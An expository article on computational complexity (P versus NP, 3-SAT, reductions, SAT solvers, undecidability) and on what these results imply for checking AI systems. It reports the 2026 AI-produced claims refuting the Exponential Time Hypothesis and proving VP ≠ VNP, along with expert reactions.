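# Computational complexity and the limits of checking and aligning AI systems

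## The difference between finding an answer and checking one

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that need grows as the problem gets larger. Its central open question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The field took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, and its results now matter to anyone who relies on an AI system. Such a system may return a delivery schedule, a mathematical proof or a thousand lines of code, and the person who receives it wants to know whether it is right without redoing the work. Quick checks exist for some problems, nobody has found them for others, and for certain questions there is a proof that no general method can exist.

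Checking the length of a route can be much easier than proving that no shorter route exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. It measured 855,597 units on the map he used, and anyone with the same data could confirm that by adding up the legs. By June 2003 researchers had established that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. They did not raise that lower bound to 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible, until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

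### Input size, running time and growth

The size of an input is the number of symbols needed to write it down, though a natural count, such as the number of places on a map, usually works too. The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it performs, such as comparing two digits, as a function of the input size n. Counting steps instead of seconds keeps the result independent of any particular machine.

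An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size n, up to a constant factor. An algorithm that takes n^3 steps handles an input of size 100 in a million steps, or a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second, and doubling the input size multiplies the time by eight. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps runs in exponential time. Each extra item in the input doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Theorists treat "polynomial" as roughly synonymous with "efficient", although an algorithm that takes n^100 steps is impractical and one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is fast enough for inputs of a few thousand items. The convention survives because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program a polynomial number of times, on inputs of polynomial size, still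 runs in polynomial time.

Inputs of the same size can differ widely in difficulty. In the worst case, someone looking for a book on an unsorted shelf of n books has to look at all n. If the book is equally likely to be anywhere on the shelf, the search takes about n/2 looks on average. An average-case statement always depends on such an assumption about how inputs arise, and it can be wrong if the assumption is wrong. A worst-case statement covers every input of a given size, including ones that never arise in practice. The standard classes of problems are defined by worst-case difficulty.

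### 3-SAT in numbers

Much of the field's work relies on a problem called 3-SAT. Each instance consists of a list of variables, which can be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" is false only if x1 is false, x2 is true and x3 is false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

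To check a proposed assignment for a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, a computer looks for one true entry in each clause, which takes about 200 steps. To find an assignment by brute force, it may have to try all 2^50, or about 10^15, which would take about 13 days at a billion assignments a second. If the 200 clauses were spread over 100 variables, checking would still take about 200 steps, but trying all 2^100 assignments would take about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe.

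Brute force is the crudest method, so these figures do not measure how hard the problem itself is. Researchers do not yet know how much better an algorithm can do on the hardest formulas. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. The theorist Lance Fortnow gives the claimed bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, but says he had not verified the proof himself.

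### P, NP and coNP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a road route of under 350 kilometres connects two towns, and satellite navigation systems routinely solve this problem.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, meaning extra information that lets a verifier confirm the answer in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial".) For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether 120 wedding guests can sit at twelve tables with no two feuding relatives at the same one is also in NP, because a seating plan that works is a certificate anyone can check. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the verifier can solve the problem without a certificate. Eurasia Review reported in December 2026 that the question of whether P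 equals NP was still unsolved on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list.

Conversely, the class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have a short certificate. One example is "Does every seating plan put two feuding relatives together?", because a single plan that keeps feuding relatives apart proves that the answer is no. To prove that the answer is yes, the couple must account for every plan, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short for such claims. Helsgaun's route raised the same problem, because proving it was the shortest meant showing that every other trip was at least as long.

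Contests between problem-solving programs show this asymmetry too. According to the results page for one 2026 track, *PB'26 competition WBO* (Pseudo-Boolean Competition, 2026), a verifier program tests every solution an entrant supplies. When an entrant answers that no solution exists, the organisers only check whether another entrant found one, and they warn that such answers are not reliable. Certificates for "no solution" exist, but they can be enormous. The competition's July 2026 slides (Pseudo-Boolean Competition, 2026) report more than 5 terabytes of proofs.

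### Turning one problem into another

Suppose a mapmaker has three colours and wants neighbouring countries to differ. Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany each border the other two. To express the task as 3-SAT, introduce nine variables, one for each pairing of a country with a colour, so that "B-red" is true if Belgium is red. Three clauses give every country a colour; Belgium's is "B-red or B-green or B-blue". Each border then needs three more clauses, one per colour. "Not B-red or not N-red" prevents Belgium and the Netherlands from both being red, and repeating one of its two entries brings it up to the standard length of three. The result is a formula with 9 variables and 12 clauses. Any assignment that satisfies it is a valid colouring in another notation. (If an assignment makes Belgium both red and green, the mapmaker can pick either, since no neighbour has either colour.)

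The same recipe works for maps that cannot be coloured with three colours. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so they need four colours, and the corresponding formula, with 12 variables and 22 clauses, has no satisfying assignment. For a map with c countries and b borders, the recipe yields 3c variables and c + 3b clauses, so writing the formula down takes little longer than reading the map.

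Theorists call such a translation a reduction. It is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem therefore gives a fast algorithm for the first, and if the first is hard, so is the second. For example, anyone with a fast method for 3-SAT also has a fast method for three-colouring maps, so 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

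In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability in this way, and Leonid Levin showed it independently. Their argument extends the method used for the map. Any problem in NP has a program that checks its certificates in polynomial time. Their reduction assigns a variable to each bit of that program's memory at each moment of its run, and adds clauses that require each moment to follow from the one before and the run to end in "accept". An assignment that satisfies all the clauses then describes a certificate and the run that accepts it.

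A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Three-colouring a map is too, because it is in NP and 3-SAT reduces to it. So is deciding whether a round trip through a given set of cities can stay within a given distance. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

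### Beyond NP

Some questions mix "there is" with "for every". A hospital manager may want to know whether there is a staff roster that still covers all shifts for every combination of leave days the staff could later request. Theorists build the classes of the polynomial hierarchy by alternating "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times in front of a polynomial-time check. The first level consists of NP, which uses only "there is", and coNP, which uses only "for every".

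In games, the alternation has no fixed limit. In one children's game, players take turns naming a city that begins with the last letter of the previous city, without repeats, until someone is stuck. The next player has a winning strategy if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on for as many turns as the list of cities allows. Given the list and an opening name, a computer can decide whether such a strategy exists by exploring one line of play at a time and backing up. It needs memory only for the current line, although the number of lines may be exponential. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

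A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is determining whether a given program will eventually halt or run for ever. The proof that no general test exists goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a program H always gave the right answer, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H predicts about it is false, so H cannot exist. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to settle, such as one that prints a single line and stops. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial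 question about what a program computes.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs and how the effort of solving them grows with their size. An NP-complete problem can still have an algorithm that does well on nearly everything people want solved, and SAT solvers, the programs that decide satisfiability in practice, come surprisingly close to that. Most of them use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for a variable and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that records the cause, so that it never repeats the mistake. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, note that such solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software verification with millions of variables and clauses. The same solvers fail on formulas built from the pigeonhole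 principle, even though it is obvious to people that eleven pigeons cannot occupy ten holes without sharing.

In the 2026 round of the yearly SAT Competition, the best sequential solver solved 276 inputs within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the account of a Karlsruhe research group whose own program won the parallel track. That program solved 300 inputs within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and 301 within 200 seconds on 800 cores. If the 32-core and 800-core runs used the same inputs, five times the processor time solved only one more, and the remaining inputs were far too hard for the program. In 2025 the winner solved 327 of 400 inputs, as Codel, Fazekas and colleagues report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (2025).

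Neither figure measures everyday industrial use, because the organisers look for inputs of medium difficulty. The SAT Competition's 2025 call required each team to submit 20 new inputs. At least ten had to be inputs that MiniSat, an older solver, could not solve within a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows with formula size. They took 766 hardware designs, each with a rule that the circuit must never break, and generated formulas encoding whether the circuit could break the rule at step K, for K from 1 to 100. They then timed a stripped-down solver on the formulas and fitted curves to the results. Solving time grew linearly for 333 designs, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148; the other 17 had too few data points to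 classify. These labels describe the best fit over the range tested and prove nothing about larger K. Still, some designs from the same collection scaled linearly and others exponentially, with no obvious difference in how their formulas looked. One design scaled exponentially for odd K and linearly for even K. Shuffling the order of the clauses and their entries, and occasionally swapping true and false, doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable, but it increased solving time on the linear designs by 738% on average.

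Nobody can fully explain why some formulas are easier to solve than others. For randomly generated formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty fairly well. Running times peak near the ratio at which formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Singh and colleagues point out that this has little bearing on industrial formulas. They propose that a formula is easy when a solver can work through it piece by piece while carrying forward only a small summary of what it has learned. They prove that unsatisfiable formulas with this structure have short proofs, which an idealised solver can find. They also prove a limit on any such theory, since whether a family of formulas has polynomial-size proofs is undecidable in general.

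Cryptography needs problems whose typical cases are hard, the opposite of what solver designers hope for. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, so a problem with only a few hard cases can't be used to build one. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. A laptop does it instantly, and the security of much online banking has rested on the belief that recovering the primes from their product is infeasible. That belief is unproven, since a proof that any one-way function exists would also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

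### Checking one output and checking a system

People use the word "check" both for checking a single answer and for checking the system that produces the answers, which is a much larger job. Suppose a company buys a route planner. To check one route, the company confirms that it visits every stop within the distance limit. To check the planner, the company must establish that it returns a valid route for every possible set of stops that has one. A single failure disproves this, while successful tests prove it only if they cover every possible input. Even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

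A claim about every input can still have a short proof, as Singh and colleagues show for the statement that floating-point addition, the approximate arithmetic computers use for decimals, gives the same result in either order. In general, how hard it is to check whether a system can break a rule depends on the system and on how many steps the check must cover. Whether a circuit can break its rule within a given number of steps is a question in NP, because a run that breaks the rule is a short certificate. The reassuring answer, that no such run exists, has no guaranteed short certificate. Without the limit on steps, the question is among the hardest in PSPACE, since a circuit with n bits of memory may pass through as many as 2^n states before it breaks the rule. For a program with unlimited memory, the question is undecidable, because a general test for rule-breaking would solve the halting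 problem when applied to programs that break the rule exactly when they halt.

The SAT Competition checks every answer a solver gives instead of requiring a proof that the solver is correct. Under the 2026 rules, set out in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the main track must supply a certificate with each answer, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In 2025 entrants chose among several formally verified checkers, so an error in a solver could lose it points but was very unlikely to earn it credit for a wrong answer. Codel and colleagues report that checking a proof of unsatisfiability takes roughly as long as solving, though one proof format is much faster to check, and the organisers allowed checkers 45,000 seconds and solvers 5,000. Checking catches wrong answers, but it does not guarantee that the solver will produce an answer on the next input. It also requires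 a specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy. The definition of 3-SAT supplies one, but someone who asks for a fair summary of a long meeting has none to give the checker.

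## Where P versus NP and related conjectures stand

The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time program that can decide whether a valid certificate exists without being given one. The question goes back to papers by Cook in 1971 and Levin in 1973, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000.

### Why most researchers expect P ≠ NP

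In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines the head of Meta asking an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If Facebook has three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. The same problem for groups of any size is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of other problems. People in many fields have therefore spent half a century looking for what amounts to the same fast algorithm, often without knowing it, and none has found it.

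That record of failed searches is the main reason most researchers expect P ≠ NP, but it is weaker evidence if the searchers were missing something. Theorists also failed for a quarter of a century to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that two AI companies now say is false.

Attempts to prove P ≠ NP have failed too. A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Michael Sipser, who worked on the problem in the 1980s, told Quanta Magazine in *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that there was no road map. Theorists do know that several kinds of argument cannot work.

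*Relativization.* In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. An argument that works unchanged with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. This rules out plain diagonalization, the method Turing used to build a program that does the opposite of what is predicted for it.

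Many proofs that a function needs large circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) rely on a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has, and that a computer can test for quickly. These are called natural proofs. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs large general circuits, because some functions with small circuits look random to every such test.

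Theorists had got past relativization in some results by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle argument to cover that technique as well, and called the new barrier algebrization.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its claimed refutation

If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it might still have an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) rules this out. It states that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(δn)) steps, meaning at most a fixed multiple of 2^(δn). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi were among those who proposed it in 1999. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could be true even if ETH is false.

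Theorists already had algorithms for 3-SAT that take about 1.307^n steps for n variables. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for brute force. ETH is only the conjecture that no improvement will bring the base of that exponential arbitrarily close to 1. This is weaker than the description in The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, that one has to try every combination or close to it. With k entries per clause, according to *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, all the known approaches took 2^(n(1−1/O(k))) steps in the worst case, which approaches brute force as k grows.

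On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted ETH. The technology site Enter.co reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The proof gives an algorithm that makes no random choices and exactly counts the satisfying assignments of formulas whose clauses have at most k entries, for any fixed k. Counting is more than a refutation needs, since any count above zero shows that the formula is satisfiable. OpenAI says that the algorithm runs in subexponential time, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* adds that it uses only a polynomial amount of memory. According to the Czech site Root.cz, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. Port notes in *OpenAI tehisaru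 kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, that Anthropic published a similar result a few hours after OpenAI.

"Subexponential" covers a wide range of running times. Suppose one algorithm took 2^(n/log2 n) steps and another took 2^(50n/log2 n). Both would be subexponential, and either would refute ETH. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the first would need about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^116 for the 1.307^n method. The second would be far slower than brute force at that size, and would become faster than the 1.307^n method only beyond about 10^39 variables. A refutation of ETH therefore need not help anyone solve an actual formula. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind most practical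 SAT solvers.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review. Enter.co reports that they warned against treating their involvement as certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. OpenAI also offered to pay for a conference on the result. A day earlier, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that AI companies not give chosen individuals priority access to results. UA.News lists biased selection and borrowed reputation among the panel's reasons.

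The reviewers had mixed reactions to the news. Williams had doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated, according to The News International, while Paturi was surprised and said that existing research built around it would not disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED, reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of UC Santa Barbara estimated that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

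In December, Eurasia Review still described both companies' algorithms as claims, but Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had by then accepted the refutation. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he says he assumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because both have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean files. His assumption relies on the companies' track record and does not replace the review.

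### The determinant and the permanent

On 23 November 2026, four weeks after the ETH announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that a certain computation is hard. Anthropic published about six hours earlier than OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine. The proofs concern a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number.

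For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are calculated from all the products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. Even a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, so adding them up one by one is slow.

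Gaussian elimination is a shortcut for computing the determinant. It subtracts multiples of one row from another, which never changes the determinant, until only one product remains to be computed. The same shortcut can give the wrong answer for the permanent, because these subtractions can change it. For example, the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has determinant 0 and permanent 2. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves a second row of zeros, so the determinant is still 0, but the permanent drops from 2 to 0.

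The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s is also a count. Suppose that a 1 means that the worker in that row can do the job in that column, and a 0 means that the worker can't. Each product equal to 1 then represents one way to give every worker a different job, and the permanent is the number of ways. For example, if two workers can each do either of two jobs, the permanent is 2. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP, even when every entry is 0 or 1. Seinosuke Toda later showed that the entire polynomial hierarchy reduces to such counting.

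Valiant hoped that algebra would make the difference between the two functions easier to prove. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, reusing intermediate results as often as it likes. VP consists of the families of polynomials of moderate degree that circuits of polynomial size can compute, and the determinant is one of them. VNP consists of the sums one gets by taking a polynomial in VP and adding up its values over every 0-or-1 setting of some extra variables, of which there may be exponentially many. Where NP asks whether some certificate works, VNP adds up a value over all of them. Valiant showed that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly when no circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent. (The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. There plus and minus are the same,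 and the permanent equals the determinant.)

Anthropic's lower bound on the size of a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix is 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Ignoring the constant, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power (log2 n)^(1/3). This power eventually exceeds every fixed number, which is all the conjecture requires, but it grows very slowly. It is about 2.2 for n = 1,024 and reaches 10 only when n is 2^1000. The best known circuits have size around 2^n, so the size the permanent actually requires could still lie almost anywhere in between.

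Both proofs first compress the problem and then diagonalize, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He thinks the diagonalization gets them past the natural proofs barrier, but says he cannot yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization. Both companies supplied Lean versions. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, but that no full review by human mathematicians was on record. NDTV quotes a statement in Anthropic's documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

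Even if both proofs are right, they do not show that P and NP differ, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, whereas an ordinary program can also read the individual digits of a number and act on them, so it might compute the permanent quickly even if algebraic circuits cannot. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of testing whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. Random inputs are enough for this test, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is zero at only a small share of the points. The corresponding question for logical circuits, whether any input makes them output "true", is satisfiability, which is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers of gates.

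### How near specialists think a proof is

In his 24 November post, Aaronson says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These are small changes for two such major results.

His view of how soon a proof might come changed much more. The standard method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^3 steps, and Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s that about n^2.81 are enough. Many theorists were confident that the exponent could fall to 2, or as close to 2 as one liked. Later on 24 November, OpenAI released a claimed proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. In his post the next day, Aaronson says that he had never expected proving that the exponent must be above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and that he now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". If the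 claim stands, expert opinion was too optimistic about algorithms for matrix multiplication and too pessimistic about the algorithms that ETH rules out.

Fortnow disagrees about the timing. On 24 November, in his post on VP ≠ VNP, he called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine", and on 3 December, after the matrix result, he told new readers of the blog not to hold their breath. He believes the problem requires techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. His own record is a reason for caution about this forecast. In his post of 4 November, he said that in 2022 he had written that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and had failed to imagine that in less than five years it would be finding proofs itself.

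They disagree about whether the new methods will work outside algebra. The matrix bound, the bound on the permanent, and a third result on the Fourier transform, which OpenAI released the same evening, all hold for a model of computation built from arithmetic operations. Theorists had sought lower bounds like these for decades, which supports Aaronson. But a proof of P ≠ NP must limit what an ordinary program can do with bits, and none of these results does that. Varun Kanade of Oxford told RBC-Ukraine that the VP–VNP results may bring researchers closer to P versus NP but that new approaches will probably be necessary.

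Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is one of the claimed proofs of P ≠ NP. It offers a Lean proof that any circuit for the Hamiltonian cycle problem (does a network have a round trip that visits every point exactly once?) must be exponentially large, which would imply P ≠ NP. But the proof relies on two axioms, which Lean accepts without checking. Mintpath describes them as classical results with published proofs, but a mistake in how either one is stated in Lean could invalidate the proof. Fortnow's December post treats P versus NP as open.

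### What this changes for arguments about AI

The argument that no fast method can find every flaw in an AI system because the task is NP-hard depends on P ≠ NP. The algorithms for 3-SAT and the proofs about the permanent do not weaken this argument, but it does not establish a specific running time. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It would be compatible with an algorithm that takes n^(log2 n) steps, which would process an input of size 100 in about five hours at a billion steps a second.

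Claims that a check "needs exponential time" often rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The proofs reduce 3-SAT to the checking task and track how the size changes. If a formula with n variables becomes a task of size 10n, then ETH implies that tasks of size N need about 2^(δN/10) steps, for some constant δ > 0. If ETH is false, the same reduction shows only that the task has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and an exponential bound would need another basis.

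The task may still take exponential time, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT speeds up another problem only if that problem translates into a formula with few variables. Colouring a map of c countries with three colours uses 3c variables, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for map colouring. For finding a round trip through c cities, the obvious translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position on the route, or c² in all. A running time that is subexponential in c² can still exceed the roughly 2^c steps that known methods need.

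A refutation would also remove the support for some claims about problems that are already in P. Under the Strong ETH, a sharper version of the hypothesis, the time needed to solve satisfiability comes arbitrarily close to 2^n as clauses get longer. OpenAI's algorithm would refute this too, since it covers every fixed clause length. Theorists have used the Strong ETH to argue, for example, that exact self-attention, the step in which a language model compares every word of a text with every other, cannot take much less than n² time for n words. Many such arguments rely on an intermediate conjecture that no method of finding two vectors in a list with no 1 in the same position is much faster than comparing all pairs. The Strong ETH implies that conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if the Strong ETH is false. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture*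 (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) gave separate evidence for the conjecture by showing that its failure would also affect two other problems on which researchers were far from even tiny improvements.

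## What would follow if P equalled NP

If P equalled NP, the yes-or-no questions in NP would have fast algorithms. Those algorithms could also be used to find solutions, such as the actual route for someone planning a trip, and to answer many questions that, as far as anyone knows, lie outside NP.

### From yes-or-no answers to solutions

Suppose a fast program decides whether a formula is satisfiable but never gives an assignment. We can still find one by setting one variable at a time and rerunning the program. Take the four clauses "x1 or x2", "not x1 or x3", "not x1 or not x3" and "not x2 or not x3". The program answers "yes" for the whole formula. If we set x1 to true, the second and third clauses require x3 to be both true and false, so the answer is "no" and x1 must be false. We then set x2 to true. The answer is "yes", because x3 can still be false, so we keep x2 true. Setting x3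 to true then violates the last clause, so the answer is "no" and x3 must be false. The solution is x1 false, x2 true and x3 false.

The method runs the program once for the whole formula and once for each variable. A formula with 1,000 variables takes 1,001 runs, whereas brute force may have to try 2^1000 assignments. Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) gives the general version, which finds a certificate for any problem in NP one bit at a time.

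What the program can find depends on which yes-or-no question it answers. Theorists have had a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime since 2002, but the test does not give the factors of a composite number. A program that decided whether a number has a divisor between 2 and k would let us find them, because we could vary k to home in on the smallest divisor. The same approach finds the best solution to an optimisation problem. Starting from a range of a million units, about 20 questions of the form "Is there a trip no longer than K?" would find the exact length of the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. One question would be whether there is a trip of 855,596 units or less, and the answer "no" would replace the proof that took 85 years of computer time.

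### Why the polynomial hierarchy would collapse

If P = NP, every problem in coNP is also in P, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an algorithm that is always correct gives an algorithm for the opposite question. For example, an algorithm that decides whether some seating plan keeps all feuding relatives apart can be used this way to decide whether every plan puts two of them together.

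The hospital manager wants a staff roster that covers all shifts for every combination of leave days. Deciding whether a given roster does this is a coNP problem, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time program can solve it. Deciding whether any such roster exists is then in NP, because the program can check a proposed roster in polynomial time, and therefore also in P. Repeating this step removes any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", so the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P.

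Each alternation makes the algorithm slower. If the algorithm for satisfiability takes s^3 steps on a formula of size s, then checking one roster of size n takes about n^3 steps. A formula describing this check has size about n^3, so finding a roster takes about n^9 steps, and a third alternation brings the total to n^27. The total remains polynomial as long as the number of alternations is fixed. In the city-naming game, the number of turns grows with the list of cities, so the exponent would grow too and the argument fails. For the same reason, Aaronson notes that chess on larger and larger boards, with a limit on the number of moves, might stay hard even if P = NP. It would become easy if P equalled PSPACE, which is a stronger statement.

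Exact counting might stay hard too. Larry Stockmeyer showed that if P = NP, a computer could estimate the number of certificates to within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P = NP would also make it possible to compute the exact number in polynomial time.

### Training and verifying AI systems

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A bank might use one to approve or refuse loans, and want a higher income, with everything else equal, never to turn an approval into a refusal.

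Whether some pair of applications breaks the rule is a question in NP, because anyone given such a pair can check it by running the network on both applications and comparing the results. If P = NP, the bit-by-bit search would find such a pair whenever one existed. If none existed, the bank would know that the rule held for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in its records. Stockmeyer's method would also estimate how many pairs broke the rule.

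The question of whether some setting of the weights obeys the rule for every pair is one level higher in the hierarchy, because it puts "there is" in front of "for every". Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) works through a problem of the same form from chip design, finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function. If P = NP, engineers could first build a fast test of whether a circuit gives the right output on every input, and then search for the smallest circuit that passes. The bank could search for weights in the same two stages. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts the weights to do better on a set of examples, which guarantees nothing about other inputs.

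Learning from examples would become a search for the smallest circuit that fits the data. Deciding whether a circuit with at most s gates can give the recorded output for every example is a problem in NP, because the circuit itself serves as the certificate. Impagliazzo expected that a computer with no knowledge of grammar could learn to recognise grammatical English this way from enough correct and incorrect sentences, provided that people themselves use a simple algorithm to do it. Aaronson suggests searching for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Such a program might need to encode many of the principles of human intelligence.

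A small circuit that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. Fewer than 2^10,001 circuits have descriptions of at most 10,000 bits. A circuit that is wrong in more than 1% of cases fits m randomly drawn examples with probability at most 0.99^m. With 700,000 examples, the chance that any such circuit fits them all is far below one in a million. Any circuit of this size that the search returned would therefore almost certainly be right in at least 99% of new cases from the same source. The calculation does not cover cases from other sources. The circuit would not come with an explanation of how it worked, though its owner could use the same algorithm to test precise claims about it.

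### What could still go wrong

A proof of P = NP might not contain an algorithm. For example, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theory implies that, for each k, a fast algorithm exists for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossings on a surface with k handles (a doughnut has one). But the algorithm needs a finite list of forbidden patterns, and nobody knows how to find the list for a given k. Donald Knuth has speculated that someone will prove P = NP this way. Aaronson sees no clear evidence for that, and adds that such a proof would give people an enormous incentive to find the algorithm.

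The algorithm might also be too slow to use. One that takes n^100 steps overtakes brute force only at about n = 1,000, where both need roughly 10^300 steps, so it would be useless at every size. Lipton (2012), in *why we lose sleep some nights*, calls such algorithms "galactic" and thinks that modern cryptography could survive one. *AI’s assault on the impossible* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, as saying that almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". However, according to Aaronson, when the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem takes n^6 or n^10 steps, researchers often find a faster one later, or the algorithm turns out to run much faster than its guarantee.

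If P equalled NP, an algorithm we already have, Levin's universal search, would find solutions to NP problems in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side. The first program on its list gets half of the running time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The search tests each output and stops when one is a solution. If program number k finds solutions quickly, Levin's search takes at most about 2^k times as long, plus the time for testing. Since k does not depend on the size of the problem, the search is as fast as the best possible algorithm up to a constant factor. But that constant is enormous. It is about 10^301 for k = 1,000, and any useful program would be much further down the list.

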